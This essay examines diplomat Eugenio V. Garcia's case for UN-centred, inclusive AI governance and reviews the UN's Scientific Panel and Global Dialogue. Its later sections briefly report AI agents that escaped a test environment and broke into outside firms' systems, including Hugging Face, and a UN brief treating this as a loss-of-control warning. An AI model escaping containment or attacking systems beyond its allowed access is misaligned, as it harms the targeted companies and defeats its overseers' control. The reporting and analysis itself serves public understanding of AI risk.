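# Eugenio V. Garcia on multilateralism and the United Nations' role in governing AI

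## Garcia's career, his writings on AI and the terms of the debate

Eugenio Vargas Garcia is a Brazilian career diplomat and historian of international relations who writes about how countries should govern artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that rules for AI are unlikely to work worldwide unless countries of all political persuasions, including poor ones, help write them and consent to them, and that the United Nations (UN) is the natural place to attempt this. Many people disagree, and others agree but doubt that it can be done. A few countries and companies build the most capable AI systems, and small groups of mostly rich states wrote several of the first sets of rules. The UN includes nearly every country, but it moves slowly and can seldom compel its members to act.

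### Career

Garcia came to AI through his work on the UN. According to the United Nations' profile *Eugenio V. Garcia*, he served at embassies in London, Mexico City and Asunción and at Brazil's mission to the UN in New York, where he was deputy political coordinator of the team that handled Brazil's temporary seat on the Security Council in 2010 and 2011. From 2015 to 2018 he ran the UN division of the foreign ministry in Brasília. He then returned to New York as a senior adviser to the President of the General Assembly and led the President's team on peace and security, humanitarian and legal affairs during the Assembly's 73rd session. When the presidency changed, as it does every year, he stayed on for the 74th session. The later United Nations profile lists peacekeeping, the Security Council and cybersecurity among his subjects, and both profiles list AI as a research interest.

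By late 2022, when he published *A Green-Digital Post-Bicentennial* (Garcia, 2022), he was deputy consul general in San Francisco and head of science, technology and innovation there, which made him Brazil's envoy to Silicon Valley. He later returned to Brasília, and CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy think tank, has listed him as director of the ministry's Department of Science, Technology, Innovation and Intellectual Property. The programme of IAI's *Workshop de Diplomacia Cientifica*, apparently from August 2025, still lists him at the ministry, speaking on innovation diplomacy and the Brazilian government's view of it.

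It is less certain that he holds the same job today. Silva (2026) reported in *O plano do Itamaraty para o xadrez global das big techs* that the ministry issued new internal rules in September 2026, splitting its technology work into political and commercial branches. The change may have affected his department.

Garcia writes in a personal capacity, and his 2022 articles carry a disclaimer that the opinions are his own. But his writing is not entirely separate from his official role. In *Technology for Whom and for What?*, Garcia (2025) gives the ministry as his affiliation and cites Brazil's 2024 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, as an example of the approach he wants. He also draws on an internal paper from one of the G20's working groups. He writes as an insider, and on this evidence his views are fairly close to his government's.

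Garcia also writes as a historian in the 2022 article, where he divides Brazilian foreign policy into hundred-year phases according to the basis of the economy: primary exports such as coffee after 1822, industry after 1922, and a "green-digital" economy in the century now beginning. He argues that Brazil came late to each industrial revolution (the Portuguese crown banned factories in the colony in 1785) and warns that it could be late again.

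The same article briefly discusses bargaining with great powers. In 1940, with the world polarised, Brazil won American support for its first big steelworks. After the war the United States had no serious rival in Brazil, and this bargaining no longer worked. Garcia concludes that exploiting competition between major powers may bring an occasional benefit but cannot support a lasting strategy. This conclusion is relevant to his current advice to developing countries on how to act between Washington and Beijing.

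### Writings on AI

Garcia put his question most directly in a book chapter, "Multilateralism and Artificial Intelligence: What Role for the United Nations?" It is the third of ten chapters in Tinnirello's edited volume *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It is just under thirty pages long and sits between a survey of governance trends by Inga Ulnicane and colleagues and a chapter on autonomous weapons by Alfredo Toro Carnevali. The publisher, Routledge, offers only the Ulnicane chapter for free and provides no abstract of Garcia's, so readers without the book have to take his answer from his freely available essays.

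Garcia's essays run from 2019 to 2025. One from 2019 and another called "Killed by algorithms" deal with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. (Denise Garcia, a scholar at Northeastern University who also writes on military AI, is a different person.) In 2022 he published "AI Diplomacy", which makes five recommendations to developing countries, and "What is Tech Diplomacy?", which tries to clarify a muddled vocabulary. "AI Risk and Global Order" (2023) asks whether AI governance would survive a "Tech Cold War", the division of technology and its rules into rival American and Chinese blocs. "Technology for Whom and for What?", published in the journal *Global Policy* in July 2025, argues for technology diplomacy that puts development first.

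All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, published an undated interview titled *How Eugenio V Garcia is Helping to Co-Create a Better Tech Future*. It most likely includes part of somebody else's interview by mistake. In one answer the speaker describes helping funders design grant and investment programmes, which is not a diplomat's work, and the introduction refers to Garcia as "her". The other answers match passages of the 2025 article nearly word for word, so readers lose little by using the article instead.

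### Multilateral, club and multi-stakeholder governance

Multilateralism, the first word of the chapter's title, means cooperation among many states under general rules that apply to all of them, usually through a standing organisation. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, names general principles and the coordination of relations among states as its two key features. Separate bargains in which one government promises each partner something different are not multilateral in this sense, even if they involve dozens of countries. A clear example on AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021 and which addresses all of them in the same terms.

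Club governance is rule-making by a small, selected group of states. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. Brazil is not a member but signed up to the principles. A club can invite outsiders to accept a finished text, but it less often lets them help write it. This is the basis of Garcia's objection to agreements among "like-minded" countries, those that work together because they share political values or interests.

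In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, civil society and researchers take part alongside states. NETmundial+10, a meeting on internet governance and digital policy held in São Paulo in April 2024, produced a joint statement in this way. Garcia cites it when he calls for broad representation of "the world's majority".

Multilateral governance can be combined with multi-stakeholder governance, though people often treat them as alternatives. Multilateral and club governance differ in which states take part. Multi-stakeholder governance concerns who takes part besides states, so it is compatible with either. The Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024, was a multilateral text, but the UN office that coordinated the talks also consulted companies and civil society. Garcia wants this combination. He uses the word "co-governance"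 for rule-making in which all interested parties, including developing countries, take part and consent, and he adds that a multi-stakeholder process still needs states "on board".

Agreement among nearly two hundred governments does not by itself make a text binding. The UNESCO and OECD texts are both voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, expected some AI commitments to become part of binding international law and others to stay voluntary, across a mix of arrangements that included like-minded groups and multi-stakeholder ones.

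Brazil's practice is more mixed than Garcia's vocabulary might suggest. Silva reported that under the ministry's 2026 rules, a division for digital affairs coordinates the country's position in forums such as the G20, the OECD and BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Russia, India and China. These are all clubs of some kind, and a diplomat who prefers the UN may still have to take part in them.

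### What the General Assembly and the Security Council can require of states

People who speak of "the UN" making rules for AI usually mean one of two organs, which have very different powers under the UN Charter. In the General Assembly, each member has one vote. Its resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations, so a state that votes for one makes a political commitment, but no state breaks the law by ignoring it. The Assembly does bind members on the UN's internal affairs, above all the budget. It can set up new bodies, as it did in August 2025 with a scientific panel on AI. It can also adopt the text of a treaty, as it did in December 2024 with the convention against cybercrime, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

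The Security Council has fifteen members, and the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Such a decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council mostly deals with particular crises rather than making laws for all states, but there are exceptions such as resolution 1540 of 2004, which ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups.

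A resolution of that type on a dangerous use of AI is legally conceivable, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each block it alone.

In late September 2025, both organs heard senior officials and industry figures speak on the need for closer international scrutiny of AI, as Klare (2025) recounts in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Such speeches are not binding. Outside the narrow field of Security Council decisions, the UN makes rules by getting states to agree to them. Garcia's stress on consent may be a moral preference, but it is also a fair description of how the organisation has to work.

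### Tech diplomacy

Garcia's most widely used contribution is his definition of "tech diplomacy". In 2017 Denmark became the first country to send an ambassador to the technology industry, and other governments followed with envoys under a confusing range of titles. Writing for Beyond the Horizon, a strategic studies group, Garcia proposed that the term should mean international relations, dialogue and negotiation on "global digital policy and emerging technological issues" among states, companies, civil society and other groups.

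He arrives at it by working outwards from narrower terms:

- E-diplomacy is the use of electronic tools, such as a foreign ministry's social media accounts.
- Cyber diplomacy deals mainly with security: norms for how states behave online, measures to build confidence between them, and the defence of critical infrastructure. The UN has had the subject on its agenda since 1998.
- Digital diplomacy takes in the tools and also the topics that arise where diplomacy meets the internet, among them privacy, disinformation and the flow of data across borders.
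- Tech diplomacy contains all of these and adds technologies that are not chiefly about the internet, such as AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and synthetic biology.

Garcia admits that, tidy as the scheme is, the ambiguities will not go away easily and the meaning of the terms will ultimately depend on how people use them. He also does not limit diplomacy to states. He has written elsewhere that it originated in the Paleolithic, in a first encounter between two bands of hunter-gatherers, and on that view it is not strange for a diplomat to negotiate with a company. He still considers states the most important political units, but not the only actors in diplomacy.

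Others soon adopted the definition. Buckup and Canazza used it in early 2023 in *What is tech diplomacy and why does it matter?*, which explained the field to readers of the World Economic Forum. The Forum was then helping to launch a network of tech diplomats in San Francisco, and Garcia was among the participants. Buckup and Canazza counted around 20 formal or acting tech envoys among the more than 70 consulates in the area. Tech diplomacy has also spread beyond the rich countries that began it, a trend Devex covered in *Why more lower income nations are engaging in tech diplomacy*.

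Scholars have been more critical. In *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) call Garcia's definition a "valuable first attempt" and then revise it. They see fields that overlap to varying degrees, whereas Garcia draws them as nested circles. They also limit "digital diplomacy" to the use of digital tools, leaving out the topics that Garcia includes. They say more than two dozen countries have tech diplomats.

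Bjola and Kornprobst also give companies a larger part than Garcia does. They write that expertise makes technology firms more powerful than most states, and that the great powers of the future may not be states. Garcia's definition has room for companies, but he favours a forum whose members are all governments. If Bjola and Kornprobst are right about where power is going, getting every state's consent would still leave out some of the actors whose consent matters most.

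## Why Garcia wants all countries involved in making AI rules

Of Garcia's freely available writings, "Technology for Whom and for What?" contains the fullest version of his case. He spreads it over several pages and never sets it out formally, but put in order it runs roughly like this:

1. AI affects people in every country.
2. Private companies in a few countries do most of the advanced development.
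3. States that took no part in negotiating an agreement may reject it.
4. Agreements among like-minded countries are therefore unlikely to become global.
5. The UN includes nearly every state, so it is well placed to host the negotiations.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI's effects are global or that few countries build it. People disagree about what follows.

### Worldwide effects, few developers

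Garcia is concerned with whom AI suits as well as who owns it. He writes that companies have built generative AI mainly for English speakers, while developing countries supply data and raw materials, and underpaid workers label the training examples. People in those countries then use products designed for other places, possibly with biased data.

The fullest official statement of this view is *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group formed under the Secretary-General in October 2023. The group points out that national regulations apply only within a country's borders, and that leading AI companies often have more influence over how people use their systems than most countries acting alone. It also found that none of the top hundred computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country.

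The UN's blueprint for governing AI calls the need for global governance "irrefutable". In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objects that the blueprint never establishes this need. He was working from a leaked draft, but the final text also says "irrefutable". Kerry accepts that countries need to cooperate on AI but denies that this requires global governance. He seems right on this narrow point. The American central bank sets interest rates that affect most of the world without giving it a vote. People may find that unfair, but anyone who thinks AI rules need wider consent has to explain why.

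A more specific objection about safety is that if the most advanced systems pose the gravest dangers, agreement among the few states that host their developers might remove most of the risk. Adan presents this objection fairly in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the research organisation GovAI shortly before the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. She answers that capabilities become more widely available as development gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. AI tools for designing biological molecules need comparatively little computing power, so a single country that lets someone publish a dangerous one could undo everybody else's precautions.

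In a footnote, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI writes that states can enforce "red lines" for AI only with global buy-in. But it also notes that while any given system gets cheaper over time, the most advanced systems, arguably the most important to control, get more expensive. So the number of states that matter is small for dangers from today's most advanced systems and grows as the same capabilities get cheaper.

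### The 118 countries outside

The advisory body also tried to measure exclusion by counting how many of the UN's 193 member states were party to each of seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives. These were the OECD principles of 2019, the G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

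Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 14 were party to between four and six, and 54 to between one and three. The remaining 118 were party to none. By the UN's regional groups, they were distributed like this:

| Regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
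| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The regional pattern is stark, and it bears out Garcia's complaint that small groups wrote much of the early material without most of the developing world. (Brazil, as a member of the G20, is not one of the 118.)

But the count has limits. Only G7 members could have scored seven, because one of the texts is a statement by G7 ministers. The sample omits regional agreements. It also omits UNESCO's ethics recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which states adopted without excluding anyone. The count therefore measures exclusion from selective groups, and many of the 118 countries had agreed to AI texts elsewhere. It also gives a government that signed a finished declaration the same score as one that drafted it.

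Kerry adds that the count overlooks indirect participation. The G7 invites African Union leaders to its summits, for example, and he names 19 countries of the Global South that take part in at least one non-UN effort. These examples support his point less than they seem to, because most of the 19 had signed the OECD principles or the Bletchley declaration and so were already counted as participants, and inviting the African Union's leaders gives any particular African state only a limited role.

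According to slides that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI prepared after the report, 9 of the 118 countries are among the top 60 AI nations. This suggests that bringing in the other 109 would do more to make the rules fair and eventually widen their reach than to control the most advanced systems.

The numbers also went out of date within months, as the body's members had predicted. Natorski reports that the group supporting the G7's "Hiroshima process", a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, had grown to 54 states and the European Union. More than 60 countries endorsed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. Counting these initiatives would probably lower the figure of 118.

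Natorski starts from the same puzzle, that frameworks multiply while only a few states take part actively and continuously in the main ones. He draws partly on the advisory body for this, so his chapter does not independently confirm the numbers. He also looks more closely at the UN, where every state has a seat. Even there, he finds that involvement varies with states' interests, the UN's procedures and the size of their diplomatic services, and he mentions the "indifference" of many members. He concludes that the UN is only an "additional layer" beside the clubs. If that is right, universal membership will not by itself produce the universal participation that Garcia wants. Natorski does not discuss Garcia's argument or cite his chapter; the Garcia in his reference list is Denise Garcia.

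### Do outsiders reject what clubs agree?

Garcia writes that agreements might fail because "powerful states and key players" who did not join the negotiations reject them in part or in full. This is a good reason to include China but a much weaker reason to include Tonga, whose absence would not cause an AI agreement to collapse. For small and poor states, he relies more on an independent argument about legitimacy. He doubts that agreements among like-minded states can become the "primary source of legitimacy" for global rules if they ignore everyone else's needs.

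The historical evidence for the practical claim is mixed. Adan cites two exclusive deals that failed, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and says they seemingly faltered because exclusion bred mistrust. The examples fit this explanation poorly because parties to the negotiations were mostly responsible for both failures. Talks on the first collapsed in 1998 after France, an OECD member, pulled out, and the European Parliament voted down the second in 2012 although the EU had helped to negotiate it.

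Adan also gives examples on the other side. The global minimum tax on companies began in the OECD and the G20 and expanded to more than 130 countries, and many governments borrowed from the EU's data protection law. The Hiroshima process gained dozens of supporters beyond the G7. But it is voluntary and requires little of participants, so its growth is weak evidence that outsiders would accept a club's rules if those rules were burdensome.

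Including a state does not guarantee its agreement. The United States and the United Kingdom took part in the Paris summit but refused to sign its statement. Natorski attributes their refusal to the statement's mention of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Iran and Russia participated throughout the UNESCO negotiations and obstructed them, although the text eventually passed.

Kerry also argues that the G7 countries have the most pressing need to act, because AI has advanced furthest there, and that small like-minded groups move faster and get more concrete results than 193 states with very different interests. In 2024 he could point to the EU's AI legislation, a Canadian bill, President Biden's executive order on AI and a British-appointed panel of scientists. Small groups do act quickly, but their work can depend heavily on who wins the next election. President Trump revoked Biden's order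 in January 2025, and the Canadian bill lapsed the same month.

Adan concedes that small groups reach consensus more easily, but she worries about what they fix in place while other countries are absent. A poor country may see an early framework built around stopping the spread of dangerous technology as a plan to stop the country's own development, and the framework may be hard to change later. The advisory body's members doubt that clubs that let outsiders sign up afterwards bring in enough countries quickly enough.

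### The "Tech Cold War"

Garcia objects both to agreements among like-minded countries and to the idea that often accompanies them, that democracies must win a technology race against autocracies. He cites as an example Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which follows the contest between the United States and China over data, computing power, talent and institutions. Garcia calls the account thorough but asks what it offers a country whose problems are poverty and unreliable electricity. He adds that tech diplomacy itself began in San Francisco among like-minded governments worried about authoritarian ones.

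Garcia's most concrete example is 5G. Many African and Southeast Asian countries bought affordable Chinese networks that came with investment. But a country that moves too close to China this way risks American sanctions or losing access to American markets and technology. The big companies design for American and Chinese customers, and each power pushes its own technical standards, so developing countries can end up paying more for technology that suits them less, whichever side they choose. Garcia advises them to decide case by case, according to their own interests.

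Other scholars share some of this scepticism. He and Heeks (2025) reviewed the literature in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* and found critics who say the narrative exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and makes cooperation harder. He and Heeks call for more research on the strategies of third countries. Their review examines how people argue about the rivalry, but does not measure which country leads.

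In Garcia's own government, President Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, Celso Amorim, says the AI race has "two poles, the United States and China", and that neither Latin America nor Europe leads it. He was speaking at a security conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026, according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*. This need not contradict Garcia, because two countries can dominate a technology without every other country having to pick one of them. Amorim wants Brazil to draw capital and technology from both rather than pick one. Garcia has less faith in that kind of bargaining, with Brazil's steelworks deal of 1940 in mind.

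Amorim's case for multilateralism differs slightly from Garcia's. Without multilateral rules, he said, a world of several powers could divide into spheres of influence. But if power is too concentrated, strong states can use international organisations to pursue their own policies. Garcia wants the UN to protect weaker countries from the rivalry, but on Amorim's account it can do so only if power is already fairly spread out, which is not the case in AI.

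Garcia also says little about the compromises needed to get everyone's consent. Some governments use AI to watch their own citizens, and a text they are willing to sign will probably be vague about surveillance. Democracies that prefer to negotiate among themselves may be protecting an advantage, but some of them also want stronger language on human rights than the whole UN would accept.

### What a seat at the UN is worth

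Garcia is tentative about the UN itself. A multilateral setting "could probably help" with representation, he writes, and the UN would be in a "privileged position" to provide the platform. But he admits to "a crisis of confidence in international institutions". Governments agree on some broad principles but on little about how to carry them out, and much of the machinery, including technical standards, does not exist yet. He offers no real solution, though he is encouraged by the Global Digital Compact, where he says developing countries contributed at every stage. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke calls the UN's new Global Dialogue a test of whether the multilateral system can establish legitimate and inclusive oversight.

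Even a UN that worked well might not give poor countries much say. A delegation of three people covering every committee in New York cannot follow AI closely and may end up voting with its regional group. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI warns that representation is not enough unless somebody carries out the commitments.

Garcia's practical advice to developing countries can be read as an answer to this. He recommends that they:

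- appoint a tech ambassador or envoy with a worldwide mandate and close ties to scientists and companies at home;
- build a core team of specialists in the foreign ministry and post others to embassies, consulates and international organisations where technology matters most;
- write a foreign policy strategy for technology, so that all parts of the government pull in the same direction.

He takes these steps from a 2022 guide that Erzse and Garson wrote for the Tony Blair Institute. He also borrows their view that a government needs to be good at seeing technological change coming, coordinating its positions, and setting a clear direction based on its own priorities. He adds that governments should be realistic and begin with a few small projects in areas such as health and education where technology can help most.

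This advice is sensible, but it would help a country negotiate better in any forum, so it does not especially favour the UN. A good envoy also does not make up for a lack of data centres. Garcia accepts that only a few middle-income countries could carry out a comprehensive digital strategy without outside help. The poorest countries have the most to gain from a specialist team but are the least able to pay for one.

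### Whose consent would it take?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about preparing for the possibility that governments decide to slow the development of the most advanced AI. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the "technical and governance tools" to set the pace together, not for an immediate slowdown.

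They asked the US government to support an international effort and did not mention the UN. One signer, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said that the United States and China, along with any countries that would follow their lead, seemed to be enough to begin with. Amorim, from the opposite end of the world's power structure, also describes the United States and China as the two poles.

In some respects the necessary group is even smaller. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities. The US government needed no other country's consent for this, although it restricted access to finished models, not the research behind them. Companies can also act on their own to some extent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum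 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside firms. In September, legislators writing on the letterhead of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outside verification, because AI was likely to move faster than governments could. They did not see this as a substitute for government action.

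None of these routes begins with all 193 UN member states, and waiting for all of them would defeat the purpose. Garcia's argument for involving every country becomes more relevant the longer a slowdown lasts. As costs fall, developers in more countries could do what the two leading countries had agreed to hold back. Governments that had no part in the decision would have little reason to stop them, and might well suspect the two countries of protecting their lead. Countries outside the race also control some of the materials. Brazil has the second-largest reserves of rare earths, which go into chips, but China refines about 91 per cent of the world's supply, so Brazil's bargaining power is limited for now.

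Sharing AI's benefits is a different problem, because nobody in Washington or Beijing can determine which languages a health service in Mozambique needs or whether its clinics have the electricity to run the software. Garcia proposes shared supercomputers under multilateral control, open to experts from developing countries, and programmes designed around local needs. These efforts need the recipients' consent to work, and even Kerry calls the UN's broad membership a decisive advantage in this area.

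But the owners of the money and the computers also have to agree. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI estimated that a fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. An existing UN fund for development had received $83,155 from the private sector since 2017. At a UN event in September 2024, Google's chief executive announced $120 million for AI education and training around the world, through the company's own fund.

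## What the United Nations could do, and what it has set up

An international body on AI could provide funding, host discussions, convene a panel of scientists, write rules, carry out inspections or run a shared computer centre. People who call for "a UN body for AI" may have any of these jobs in mind. Each needs different staff and powers, and a government may want one while opposing another.

| Function | Existing model | What the UN had for AI by late 2026 |
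|---|---|---|
| Forum for talks | Internet Governance Forum | Global Dialogue |
| Scientific assessor | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Scientific Panel |
| Setter of norms | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Voluntary texts |
| Inspector with powers | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nothing |
| Provider of shared resources | The IAEA's uranium bank | Training schemes and a proposal for a fund |

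In his 2019 and 2025 essays, Garcia discusses the forum, the norms and the shared resources, but does not propose a scientific panel or an inspectorate.

### A forum and a panel of scientists

In his 2025 article, Garcia gives the UN the role of "an inclusive platform for cooperation" among states and other stakeholders. This is similar to the role of the Internet Governance Forum, which the UN has held every year since 2006. There, governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy without adopting binding decisions. A forum brings the same people together regularly in the hope that some of them will eventually be ready to negotiate.

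A scientific assessor tells governments what researchers know and how sure they are. Scientists working for the IPCC review the published research on climate change, and governments then go through the summary line by line. The process takes years, but it makes it hard for governments to disown the findings.

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a body of each kind. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, several months after Garcia had finished his article. Its main terms are these:

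- The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
- The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs as it sees fit.
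- The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alongside a larger UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.
- Neither body deals with military AI.
- Staff support has to come from existing UN resources, though states, companies and foundations may donate.

Unlike the IPCC's rules, these terms do not require governments to approve the Panel's findings. The Panel can therefore publish quickly, but no government has endorsed what it publishes.

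### Who objected

In February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the Panel's members, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but suspected a conflict of interest in the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank.

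America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel has American members even though their government opposes it, since the Secretary-General's list included two experts from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026).

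The objection could not block the Panel, because no state has a veto in the Assembly, but it may still do harm. The Panel can't compel anyone to give it information, and many of the companies whose information it most wants are American. China supports the Panel but wants it to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue", which is closer to Garcia's priorities than to those of people who worry mainly about the most advanced systems.

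The tally adds up to 121 states, so 72 of the 193 members did not vote, which is another difficulty for supporters of universal forums. Delegations miss votes for many routine reasons, but the number is consistent with Natorski's finding that many members are indifferent to the UN's work on AI.

### What the two bodies have done

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its members had about three months to write their first report, the *Preliminary Report*, which came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the economy and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The members also warn that if governments wait for proof, clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has gone. In a statement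 that appears in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

In September the Panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

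That is unusually direct and quick for a UN body. Governments would be unlikely to approve such a text line by line within a few months, the United States least of all.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In his opening speech, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common methods of assessing risk, a pledge by companies to prove that systems open to children are safe, and a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and computing power. He also wanted data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reported that his greatest concern was autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's scope.

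Participants called for a move from abstract ethics to practical implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The call required no commitments, and few people would object to it. Months earlier, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation had warned against "two days of scripted national statements" in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They hoped that the first two Dialogues would lead to a "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common framework for testing the most advanced models and a way to make national rules compatible.

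The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This will be the first time governments are asked to agree on anything as part of the Dialogue. In November 2026 the new co-chairs were planning for the consultations, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) encouraged them to use the Panel's work as a guide.

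### Norms and the Global Digital Compact

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, shows how an international body can set effective norms. It writes technical standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. A country that departs from a standard has to notify the agency, and other countries need not recognise certificates that fall below the minimum. Airlines want to fly abroad, so governments have a strong reason to comply even though ICAO cannot force them to. AI has no equivalent yet, and a company can offer a chatbot in most countries without an international certificate.

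Garcia (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, listed possible results of the UN talks on autonomous weapons: a political declaration by all or some states, a code of conduct, or negotiations on a binding treaty. He did not extend the list to civilian AI.

For digital technology generally, his 2025 proposal is a "multidimensional framework" that favours development and works against inequality and digital gaps. He wants it to cover many sectors and to have "balanced criteria", but he does not explain the criteria or say whether the framework should be binding. The best guide to its contents is a set of questions about AI that he takes from Brazil's year in charge of the G20:

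- what to do about a small group of actors controlling the skills, data and infrastructure;
- how developing countries can get access to AI and also help to develop it;
- how AI systems can reflect different languages, cultures and places;
- how to use AI against poverty;
- how countries can share knowledge and adapt systems to local conditions.

Safety is almost absent from this list, although Garcia mentions "long-term existential threats" elsewhere in the article. A framework built on these questions would mostly address who benefits from AI. It would need much more to deal with an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

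Garcia approves of the Global Digital Compact, partly because developing countries contributed to it. He also calls its results "particularly fruitful" for setting out principles of digital cooperation, and lists a dozen, from inclusive to forward-looking.

Garcia's praise fits poorly with his complaint, on the same page, that governments agree on principles but not on how to carry them out. If he is right, more principles were not the greatest need. The Compact's more useful product may be the two institutions it promised, the Panel and the Dialogue, but Garcia mentions neither and refers only in general terms to "commitments and actions".

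### Inspection

Inspectors need something they can measure and the right to access it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose staff check the declarations with visits, seals and cameras. If material goes missing, the agency can report the country to the Security Council.

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, complains in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build it. British and American government institutes test new models under voluntary agreements with the main AI laboratories. Accascina wants a small UN unit to get the same access, using technical staff and facilities the UN already has, so that the other 191 member states can have the assurance this testing gives Britain and the United States.

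Garcia admits that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in this, but says the same was true of nuclear inspection in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer, so the system mainly checks other countries. An AI agency with the same exemption for the leading powers would miss nearly all of the most advanced laboratories. Enriched uranium is also hard to make and easy to detect, while someone can copy a trained model onto a few disks.

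Accascina's proposal avoids some of these problems because it is voluntary. But a laboratory could refuse the UN's testers or stop cooperating after a bad result, so the unit would lack an inspector's powers.

### Garcia's proposals for shared resources

Garcia's most specific ideas are about sharing resources, but they take up one paragraph of a nine-page article, and he presents them as things institutions "could" do.

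One option is to make research facilities and infrastructure available to countries that cannot afford their own, "such as cloud services or supercomputers under multilateral jurisdiction". A partnership between governments and companies would give experts from developing countries access. Cloud services let a researcher in Dakar rent time over the internet on machines that a company owns, whereas an international organisation would presumably own or control a supercomputer under multilateral jurisdiction.

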